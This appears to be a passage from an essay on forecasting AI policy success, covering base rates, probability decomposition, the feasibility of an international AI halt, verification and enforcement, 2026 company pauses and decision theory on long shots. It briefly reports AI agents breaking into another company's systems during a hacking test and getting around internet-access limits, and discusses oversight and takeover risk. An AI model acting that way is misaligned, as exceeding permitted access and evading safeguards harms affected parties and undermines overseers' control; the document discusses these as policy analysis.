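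Le and colleagues no longer rely on this test and instead use a larger benchmark built from real bills. They score its forecasts by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted bills forecast correctly and the share of failed bills forecast correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. A language model given information about the bill scored 0.80, and adding the events leading up to the bill raised this to 0.89. But a rule based only on where the bill was proposed scored 0.86, so most of the model's apparent skill could come from knowing which legislatures tend to pass bills. Models that judged 329 American bills from their titles alone scored between 0.51 and 0.55.

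Even these scores may overstate the models' accuracy. The main forecasting model's training data was supposed to end in September 2021, but when asked directly, the model correctly gave four of six facts about outcomes from 2023 or later. A clean test needs measures that came after a model's training and have since passed or failed. A bill's success is known as soon as it passes, but its failure often isn't certain until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. So Le and colleagues could find only three suitable failures. They have instead stored 68 dated forecasts to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

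The effectiveness scores have been tested even less. The closest check used past disasters and scandals where an official inquiry had named the safeguard that failed. Le and colleagues' hand-coded diagnoses matched the inquiry's finding in four of eight cases, and a language model given only neutral facts matched it in eight of eleven.

Simulations of international cooperation deserve particular caution. In the newer system, 13 simulated parties discussed American controls on chip exports and formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. In another run, with instructions to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. Someone could therefore cite the first run to argue that an agreement between the two countries was hopeless, or the second to argue that it was quite likely.

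Experts have a modest record at forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts that 284 experts had made over about two decades. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. Later forecasting tournaments identified people who did consistently better, but most of the questions in those tournaments resolved within about a year. It is much harder to practise forecasting the prospects of a treaty that might take fifteen years to negotiate.

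### Starting from base rates

The rule that looked only at location did well, which suggests starting with a base rate, or how often similar attempts have succeeded. The legislative records that Le and colleagues used contain 558 AI-related bills from the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 became law. That gives a base rate of about 2.5% for an AI bill about which nothing else is known.

Some of those bills are still pending, so a few more may pass. American legislators also often copy the text of a failed bill into a larger one, so a policy can become law even if its original bill fails. And many bills have no serious backing. A bill backed by leaders of both parties should be compared with similar bills, which pass more often. A forecaster can start at 2.5% and move up for such reasons, but should state them.

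Treaties are rarer and harder to count as successes or failures. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ozone layer is recovering. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force, yet North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 2001 and 2025.

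Two of the three treaties succeeded if success means taking legal effect, and a different two succeeded if it means that the forbidden activity largely stopped. Three famous treaties are also a poor sample, because most people have forgotten the proposals that never became treaties, such as the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The success rate among signed treaties therefore overstates the chances of a proposal that no government has yet taken up.

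When there are only a few past cases, the raw success rate can be absurd. If eight comparable attempts all failed, the rate is 0%, which would mean that a ninth couldn't possibly succeed. Laplace's rule of succession is an old remedy. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of success next time at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule then gives 1/10, or 10%, after eight failures in a row. For the AI bills it gives 15/560, or 2.7%, barely different from the raw rate. With no past cases at all, it gives 1/2. The rule starts by assuming that every possible success rate is equally plausible, and that assumption matters less as cases accumulate.

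### Fifty per cent for every unknown step

Without any cases, it is tempting to break a problem into steps and give each one a 50% chance. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how badly this can go. The paper is a commentary on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive very powerful AI. In their model, any one of four things is enough for survival:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
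- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity (alignment);
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals (oversight).

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

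Grossi then notes that some methods of oversight would use AI to watch over AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. In this model, oversight is needed only after alignment has failed, so those methods would fail too. If they made up half of the original 50% chance of successful oversight, only 25% is left. Oversight now fails 75% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%. That is 50% higher than before, although Grossi describes the increase as roughly a third. A third kind of oversight works by banning the research, so it also fails if the ban has failed. If the original 50% is divided equally among all three kinds, oversight has only about a 17% chance of success, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 10.4%.

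The figure can also fall. There may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, so a modeller might add a fifth item for everything else, again with a 50% chance. This halves the original 6.25% to 3.1%. Splitting "everything else" into four possibilities, each with a 50% chance, gives 0.39%. So the same professed ignorance can give anything from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending on how the modeller divides the possibilities.

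The same trick works on AI safety measures, usually in the other direction, because survival in this model needs only one of the four items, while a measure generally needs every step to succeed. If a treaty has three steps with unknown odds (adoption, implementation and risk reduction) and each is assigned a 50% chance, the treaty has a 12.5% chance of success. A sceptic could divide adoption into agreement by the United States, agreement by China and ratification, and the chance would fall to 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, although nobody had learned anything new. A supporter could then raise it again by listing several routes to a treaty.

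One mistake in estimating a plan's odds step by step is to forget that the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones having succeeded. If Washington and Beijing had both agreed to a treaty, ratification would surely be more than 50% likely. It also helps to estimate the whole plan's chance of success from comparable cases before looking at the steps. If multiplying the steps' probabilities gives a very different number, at least one of the two estimates needs rechecking.

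Grossi is more pessimistic. He distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. Because nobody can say how many possibilities have been overlooked, he thinks there is no sensible basis for giving the "everything else" item a number or even a range. He concludes that there is probably no such basis for the chance of catastrophe either. People can only say what that chance would be under some assumption about the possibilities they have missed.

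This argument is strong for an event with no precedents. It is weaker against estimates for laws and treaties, because past attempts often failed for reasons nobody had listed beforehand, and a base rate already includes those failures. How much the base rate helps depends on how closely the new measure resembles the old ones.

Grossi also points out that trying one measure can change the odds that another will succeed. Suppose fear of AI leads to a ban on research, funding disappears, and someone eventually builds a very powerful system anyway. The methods for controlling it would then be out of date. He compares this to nuclear energy, where, according to one argument, accidents stopped much of the research that could have produced safer reactors. Anyone estimating the odds that oversight will succeed should therefore state whether they assume a failed ban, a successful one or no attempt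 at all.

### Ranges

A range reflects thin evidence better than a single figure does, but people can easily make it too narrow. Le and colleagues tested their system's recommendations by randomly changing its hand-coded inputs. The top choice stayed the same in 98.5% of trials when inputs changed by up to 0.1 either way, and in about 89% when they changed by up to 0.2. This is reassuring about small scoring errors, but an attack on the power grid changed the licence's chance of adoption by 0.74, far more than any change in the test.

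When one event matters that much, two conditional figures are more informative than one wide range. If the simulator's numbers are right, the licence has an 8% chance in ordinary times and an 82% chance just after an attack. If the chance of such an attack before the deadline were 10%, the overall chance would be 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 15.4%. A reader who thinks an attack is more likely can raise the 10% and keep the two conditional figures.

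Ranges also widen quickly when success depends on several steps. As an invented example, suppose that a government has a 5% to 40% chance of being persuaded to propose a treaty, that the proposed treaty has a 20% to 70% chance of being carried out, and that it has a 30% to 80% chance of working once carried out. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.3%, and multiplying the highest gives 22.4%. All three chances are unlikely to lie at the bottom of their ranges unless the same mistake, such as overestimating how much governments fear AI, affected every estimate.

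A range this wide can still settle some decisions. If the break-even chance is 30%, the attempt isn't worth making even on the most optimistic estimates, and if it is 0.1%, the attempt is worth making even on the most pessimistic. If it is between 0.3% and 22.4%, the answer depends on which estimates are right. The chance of persuading the government is the least certain of the three, since its highest estimate is eight times its lowest. A funder with money for only one study should probably use it to refine that estimate, perhaps by finding out how often similar campaigns have succeeded.

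## Is a general halt to AI development infeasible?

In *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023), Dung assumed that any approach requiring a moratorium on all AI research, or a massive general slowdown, was "currently infeasible". The United States and China were competing in AI, and companies and states had strong economic and geopolitical reasons to continue. He doubted that anyone could achieve the extraordinary global coordination a halt would require.

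He expected the American government to be hard to convince to attempt a halt, and to struggle even if it tried, because it has only limited power over research in other countries.

Dung qualified the assumption heavily. He was sympathetic to attempts to slow AI down, and he didn't claim that a halt was impossible or that relatively infeasible approaches are useless. But he wanted at least some approaches with a very good chance of being carried out, because otherwise the risk that people create suffering machines would remain too high. He also exempted small, local changes to the course of AI research, and thought that bans on certain autonomous weapons looked realistic. So "infeasible" in his paper means very low on a graded scale of feasibility. He made this judgement in a paper submitted in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

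### A narrower ban

A moratorium needn't cover all AI research. In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) demanded a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness". He wanted researchers to refine the terms of the ban gradually as the evidence improved.

A ban on conscious AI looks much easier to adopt than a general halt, because few companies have staked their business on building conscious machines. Fernandez and colleagues consider the benefits of conscious AI speculative, though they report that some researchers expect it to solve problems better, understand human values better, or help explain consciousness. But there is very little pressure for a ban. Fernandez and colleagues, following Metzinger, say that virtually no political party or ethics committee is standing up for conscious AI.

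Metzinger's ban is narrow if it covers only research that "directly aims at" consciousness, but it could be enormous if it also covers research that "knowingly risks" it. Dung points out that some people believe certain language models are sentient. If developers had to treat every doubtful case as sentient, building such models would probably be wrong, and so might large parts of future AI research. A company that accepts even a small chance that its next model will be conscious is knowingly taking that risk. On this broader reading, the ban comes close to the general moratorium that Dung assumed was infeasible. Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending only that nobody build conscious AI on purpose.

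A ban based on the purpose of research is hard to enforce, because a laboratory could run the same experiments and describe their aim differently, and inspectors have no reliable test for consciousness. Fernandez and colleagues mention the worry that private developers might suppress evidence of consciousness to avoid regulation. Under a ban on large training runs, inspectors could at least look for physical things, such as chips, buildings and power lines.

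Suppose, using invented figures, that the narrow ban has a 30% chance of being adopted and, if adopted, a 20% chance of being carried out, or 6% overall. If the general moratorium's chances are 2% and 50%, its overall chance is 1%. The narrow ban is then fifteen times as likely to be adopted, but only six times as likely to be both adopted and carried out. It would also do little about misuse or loss of control, the reasons most campaigners give for a halt.

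### Dung's later view

Two years later, Dung returned to international restraint in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). He and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country would gain from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. One alternative they suggest is for nations to agree not to build it. They write that cooperation and international regulation would be "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations came to understand the risks of a race.

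The two claims are compatible, although the second sounds like a change of mind. The 2023 assumption was about the chance of a moratorium in the world as it was, including the difficulty of persuading governments. The 2025 claim applies only assuming that governments already understand the risks. An agreement not to build AGI would also allow a great deal of AI research to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that estimating the likelihood of the necessary cooperation is beyond the scope of their paper, and they neither repeat nor withdraw the 2023 assumption.

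They do challenge one of the reasons for it. In 2023 Dung took the incentives to compete as given. The later paper argues that those incentives are weaker than supporters of racing believe, using payoffs for two rival countries:

| Payoffs according to | Each, if both hold back | The racer, if only one races | The other country, if only one races | Each, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
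| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change three of the payoffs. They lower the payoff when both countries race because a race makes catastrophes, including nuclear war, more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. And they raise the payoff for mutual restraint because cooperation would bring other benefits, such as joint safety research. The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but are each tempted to chase a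 hare. Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether that means holding back or racing.

They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, and their opponents dispute that order. Anyone who thinks the first country to build AGI will control the world, and that a catastrophe is unlikely, will prefer the first row.

States might also stop one another without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this could halt progress permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed the large data centres that a rival could attack. They also fear that a state might fire missiles at a data centre by mistake.

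### What enforcement would take

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that could help governments enforce a halt, and grade how ready the technology is for each. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, so they have some reason to be optimistic. Even so, only 15 measures get the top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Another 12 need significant work before anyone could use them, and 8 don't have working prototypes.

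Governments could already track shipments of AI chips, inspect declared data centres, and shut down chip factories in a way that other countries could check. It would take more work to move AI chips into a small number of registered data centres, to define which capabilities should trigger a halt, or to protect models from theft. The technology that doesn't exist yet includes secure chips that report their own location and models that outsiders can't retrain for dangerous purposes.

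These grades cover only the technology. Barnett and colleagues give their top grade to tracking the whereabouts and employers of leading researchers because it requires no new inventions, but many democracies would surely refuse to do it.

Most of the plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examine depend on at least some of the missing technology. They propose a simpler one, a moratorium on producing new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make advanced chips, and the factories are so large, expensive and fragile that rival states could easily tell whether they had shut down. Inspectors would not need to know what every existing chip was computing. But the plan works less well the later it starts, because it doesn't affect chips that companies already own. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

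*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, finds that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Most of the other methods need years of research first. A promising exception is limiting the speed of data connections into and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. A slow connection would let a data centre keep running existing models but stop it from joining a large training run elsewhere.

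But cheating on a halt is also getting easier. Developers are learning to spread a training run across many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with only about 5,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they had enough political will. Neither they nor Barnett and colleagues estimate how likely states are to have that will. But technology and political will aren't independent. Scher and Thiergart expect that good verification could help bring about agreements, since a government that refuses to sign because it couldn't detect cheating might sign once it could.

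A global halt would also require fewer governments to agree than the term suggests. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. An agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that capacity, but if either refused, the halt would probably fail.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and said that no company or country could easily do so alone. They didn't ask anyone to pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

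The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Signatories didn't agree on much beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace of development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design voluntary arrangements before the government stepped in. Although the statement is good evidence that people inside the industry want a halt to be possible, it is poor evidence that they want development to halt.

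Amodei went further in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, from Homeland Security News Wire, describes his plan in three steps. Independent safety reviewers would first work inside the companies, democratic countries would then coordinate industry standards, and global agreements would come last. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that companies should slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

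ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports that the White House's science adviser told the companies they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. He was right that each company could stop its own work. Stopping is feasible for OpenAI by Brennan and Southwood's test, because it would succeed if it tried. But the companies were complaining that none of them can slow down the whole field by stopping alone.

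OpenAI has twice paused part of its work. In July, its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September, it paused more of its work after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

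Anthropic followed on 30 November, delaying the training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

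These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. Homeland Security News Wire argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Yet Anthropic announced its delay only eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to impress investors. Southwood and Wiens would warn that one such event could be a fluke, but two companies made three pauses between them in about four months, so temporary pauses by a single company are feasible.

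OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to delay and could start again whenever they liked, and the delays lasted weeks while their competitors kept working. An enforced international halt would require governments to stop companies that wanted to continue, perhaps for decades, and to catch the ones that cheated. No government has tried this, and six weeks of voluntary delay at one company are very weak evidence about whether it would work.

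Amodei himself thinks voluntary measures aren't enough. In the second part of his essay, which he published with the announcement of the delay, he called for federal legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. If enacted, a legal limit on capabilities would be closer to a halt than any of the pauses.

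Governments have moved more slowly. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. The Korea Times notes that this didn't end their rivalry and wasn't meant to. In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on very advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments now have somewhere to discuss a halt, though neither has proposed one. This may make one of Dung's two obstacles, America's limited power over other countries, slightly less serious. The other, the difficulty of persuading the American government, remains because its president still refuses to slow down.

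### Steps that change the odds

The chance of a halt can change, partly because of what people do now. Lawford-Smith suggests that reformers can gradually weaken soft constraints until they are no longer obstacles. In her example, a government facing religious opposition to a reform could crush that opposition by force, or it could improve science education and wait.

The Korea Times recommends a sequence of this kind for AI, from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Each step would make the next a little easier. Evaluators who had worked inside several companies would know what a regulator should look for, and inspectors who had counted chips for a few years would know where most of them were.

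Research on verification tools could make a halt more likely even if it changes nobody's mind about whether to have one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious accident within ten years will make the leading governments want a halt. If verification tools are ready by then, the governments have a 50% chance of making the halt work, and if they aren't, only 10%. Without preparation there will be no tools, and the chance of a halt is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If research begun now has a 50% chance of producing the tools in time, the chance of a halt rises to 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the warning from Barnett and colleagues that without significant effort now, a halt will be difficult later even if governments want it.

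Delay can also make a halt less feasible. The world's AI chips become harder to track as more of them are made, and the moratorium on chip production loses some of its value each year it is delayed. People who want to postpone a halt may be assuming that it will still be possible when they are ready.

A goal isn't feasible, though, just because a series of steps could lead to it. Lawford-Smith notes that every country could do something now that would help end global poverty later, if all the others did the same. She doesn't want to conclude that ending poverty is feasible, since that would ignore how hard it is to get the others to act. That is one reason she judges feasibility for one agent at a time. For the American government, the later steps towards a halt depend on how China would respond to the earlier ones.

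Early steps can also turn out to be the last ones. If companies followed Schulman's advice to start with voluntary arrangements, they could already have outside evaluators, and a legislature may then decide that it doesn't need a law. Nobody has had enough experience with AI to know whether voluntary pledges lead to binding rules or replace them.

### Does calling a halt infeasible make it so?

Some critics think that calling a halt "infeasible" keeps its chance of success low, because people who believe a halt can't happen won't work for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races may convince its rival, wrongly, that mutual restraint isn't feasible, and the rival will then race too. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in 2025 that China was racing to AGI. American policies meant to win a race against China could therefore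 prompt China to start racing.

The two rows of payoffs show when this can happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other country does, so a more hopeful forecast does not change the choice. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on the forecast. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 1 × (1 − q), which is 1 + 2q. Holding back is therefore better when q is above one third. Two governments that each put the chance at 50% will both hold back, and two that each put it at 20% will both race, so in either case their actions will seem to confirm their forecasts.

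The required confidence depends on how bad it would be to hold back while the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this outcome a payoff of 0, but a government that feared permanent domination might put it at −20. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the government would need to be more than 91% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Inspections might produce that much confidence, though encouraging speeches are unlikely to.

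The usual reply is that hoping for a halt wastes effort. Money and political attention put into a hopeless treaty could have gone into safety tests or accident reporting. Mistaken hope can also be dangerous, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst outcome in the table. If the odds depend mainly on things that campaigners can't influence, such as the views of the Chinese leadership, believing in a halt won't make it more likely.

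Both sides are partly right, because the effect of calling a halt infeasible depends largely on who says it. When an American president says that his country won't slow down, Chinese officials have a reason to expect a race. A philosopher who calls a moratorium infeasible in an academic journal has almost no effect on its prospects. A large funder falls in between, because its refusal to pay for verification research could help keep verification impossible.

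The type of effort also matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that many verification tools would also help a single country regulate its own companies, so work on them would be useful even without a treaty. A campaign that only demands a treaty achieves much less if it fails. Dung's insistence on having some highly feasible approaches is a sensible precaution, and people can still pursue the less feasible ones.

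Forecasters can avoid most of the self-fulfilling effect by stating what their estimates depend on. Calling a halt "infeasible" suggests that nothing would help. A forecast of "about 2% if nobody prepares and 6% if people do" is just as pessimistic about the present, but it shows that preparation would triple the odds.

### The verdict of each standard

A general halt is feasible by the existence standard. Governments could begin with measures that need no new technology, such as inspecting data centres and closing chip factories. A serious American proposal to China would have some chance of success.

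Under the threshold standard, feasibility depends on the agent. A company that tries to pause its own training will almost certainly succeed. A single government that tries to bring about an international halt will probably fail, so a halt is infeasible for that government at any threshold most people would call reasonable. It is less clear whether the United States and China would succeed if both tried and kept trying. Scher and Thiergart's findings suggest that the two could check on each other fairly well, but nobody has tested such a system against a state determined to cheat.

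On the graded standard, a temporary pause by one company is the most feasible measure, followed by chip tracking and inspections within a single country. A ban on deliberately building conscious AI and an international halt to the most advanced systems are much less feasible. Metzinger's ban, read broadly, is among the least feasible, along with the general moratorium. The events of 2026 have probably improved the prospects of limits on the most advanced systems, because the heads of leading companies now publicly ask for them and the two main governments have agreed to talk. Those events have done much less for a moratorium on all AI research, which neither the employees, in their statement, nor Amodei, Altman or Brockman proposed. Dung's assumption, which was about that kind of moratorium, still looks correct.

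## When should a long shot be chosen over a surer measure?

A donor might do more good by supporting an international halt, even though it will probably fail, than by supporting a new safety test that a company wants to run and probably will. A measure's chance of success already reflects other people's efforts, but a donor needs to know how much their own support would raise it.

Suppose a grant would raise the test's chance of success from 0.88 to 0.90. The same grant would raise a treaty's chance from 0.02 to 0.10, perhaps by paying for inspection technology that nobody else will fund. The grant would add 0.02 to the test's chance and 0.08 to the treaty's. If the two measures were equally valuable, the money would do four times as much good spent on the treaty, even though the test would still be about nine times as likely to succeed.

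The break-even formula is easy to adapt. If p₀ is the chance of success without the support and p₁ is the chance with it, support that costs c is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₀) × v > c

To justify a grant of 10, the test has to be worth more than 500, and the treaty only more than 125.

A funder who used a feasibility threshold of 50% would make the opposite choice, because the test's chance of success is above the threshold and the treaty's is below it, with or without the grant. Over the years, that funder could pay for many tests that companies would have run anyway.

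But effort doesn't always improve a long shot's chances more than a surer measure's. The probability of success, p, often follows an S-shaped curve, so effort changes it most around 50% and little near zero or certainty. If the curve is logistic, the standard choice, equal amounts of effort add equal amounts to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The effort that raises the test from 0.88 to 0.90 would then raise the treaty only from 0.02 to about 0.024, and getting the treaty to 0.10 would take about eight times as much. Anyone who claims a gain of 0.08 for the treaty should therefore be able to explain it, for example by showing that the missing inspection technology is the main obstacle.

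### Is survival itself a long shot?

People who worry about AI also disagree about where humanity is on this curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that survival is so unlikely that even good work will barely raise the odds. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%, even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

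Karnofsky's argument rests mostly on uncertainty. Training might or might not give AI systems dangerous goals, depending on things like how accurately developers reward good behaviour. With luck, fairly ordinary precautions could keep systems of roughly human ability safe. Developers could train some AIs to point out dangers in others, and could search hard for situations in which a system misbehaves. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could help with safety research and enforcing standards. He takes the main objections seriously, including that AI could improve too fast for these measures to work, but thinks each is more likely wrong than right.

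Karnofsky didn't calculate the 10%. He thinks takeover is a fairly specific event, and that the burden of proof is on people who treat it as nearly certain. Some of his optimism also came from the models of the time, which developers had trained mostly to predict text, with very little trial-and-error learning from rewards. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers have since relied on such learning much more.

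Which measures look worthwhile depends on how likely survival seems. If survival is close to hopeless, it makes sense to put everything into buying time and hoping for a brilliant idea. If the odds are somewhere in the middle, ordinary safety research, monitoring and better security at AI companies can each help. Exaggerated pessimism can therefore push people towards long shots.

### Very small probabilities

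The expected value formula has no lower limit on p, so a one-in-a-trillion chance beats a sure benefit if the possible gain is large enough. Philosophers call it fanaticism to accept every such trade, however small the chance.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) accepts the label. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can pay for malaria prevention that will save a life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of letting blissful minds go on existing for an immensely long time. If that outcome would be good enough, the fanatic funds the research.

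Most people find it hard to accept that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a sure thing, but the conclusion is also hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which looks like a good trade. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the one before, and multiplies the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, each as attractive as the first, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

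Anyone who thinks the final ticket is worse than the first must either refuse one of the trades or hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. Refusing a trade means passing up a gain that could be arbitrarily large to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept the final ticket reckless and theories that refuse a trade timid, and they find all three options unpalatable.

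Wilkinson adds some odder problems for people who reject long shots. A common reason for rejecting them is that extra good counts for less and less as the total grows. On that view, the value of an extra life depends on how much good the world already contains, including how happy people were in ancient Egypt, so a donor choosing between two charities today might first need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

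The opposing policy is to ignore chances below some level. Bradley Monton defended it in 2019, arguing that people who always follow expected value will sometimes needlessly ruin themselves. If a stranger demands someone's savings and promises a reward tomorrow, a large enough promise will always make paying look sensible by expected value. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day.

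A cut-off like Buffon's gives answers that depend on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a treaty has a one-in-5,000 chance of causing a war. An analyst who lists ten ways the war could start, each with a chance of one in 50,000, would ignore all ten. A better version ignores the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a fixed total probability, so splitting a result into smaller possibilities makes no difference. But a tiny change in the odds can still determine whether a disaster counts.

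Expected value has a serious problem of its own, which the St Petersburg game shows. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. Every prize is finite, so someone who strictly follows expected value would rather play the game than take any prize it could pay. After winning a million, they would pay a fee to swap it for a new game, and they would know before playing that they would do this whatever they won.

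Tarsney (2026) takes this as a reason to reject full fanaticism, but he also rejects the most thorough forms of the opposite view and thinks people can rationally hold a range of attitudes in between. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind two recent arguments for fanaticism conflict with it, though narrower versions support it. He thinks every consistent view is very strange. Funders will probably have to choose their next grants before philosophers settle this question.

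### Where AI measures fall

Most of this dispute concerns probabilities far smaller than those of actual AI measures. The base rate for an AI bill in the US Congress was about 2.5%, which is 250 times Buffon's limit. Even an international halt with a 2% chance is about as likely as drawing a named card from a full pack. People can reject such measures as too expensive or too dangerous, but not because their chances of success are too small to count.

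A single supporter may add much less to the chance of success. Suppose a thousand people pay equal shares of a campaign that raises a treaty's chance by one percentage point. Each adds one in 100,000 on average, which is below Buffon's limit. If they all ignored chances that small, the campaign would not happen. Supporters would do better to judge the campaign as a whole and then decide how to share the cost.

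Tarsney uses published estimates to work through the case of engineered diseases. He starts with a 1% chance of human extinction this century, the figure from a group of skilled forecasters, and assumes that a tenth of that comes from biotechnology. If $250 billion of spending cut the biotechnology risk by one hundredth, it would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar. If survival would make room for 10¹⁷ future lives, each dollar would save about four lives on average. The best global health charities need a few thousand dollars to save one. But the result depends on the estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives, and critics have good reasons to doubt that the future would be so large.

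AI safety measures also usually make a small change to a substantial risk, for example by lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes doesn't help here, because neither the catastrophe nor its absence is improbable. The rule would have to ignore small differences in probability. Someone who always chose a small sure benefit over a cut of 0.001 percentage points would, after 10,000 such choices, have given up the chance to remove the whole 10% risk. They might well think the combined result terrible, even though they approved of each choice.

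### Measures that fail together

Several unlikely measures can together have a good chance of at least one success, but only if they don't tend to fail together. Five independent measures with a 10% chance each have about a 41% chance of at least one success. If all five depend on the same condition, such as a frightening accident that makes governments act, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 10%.

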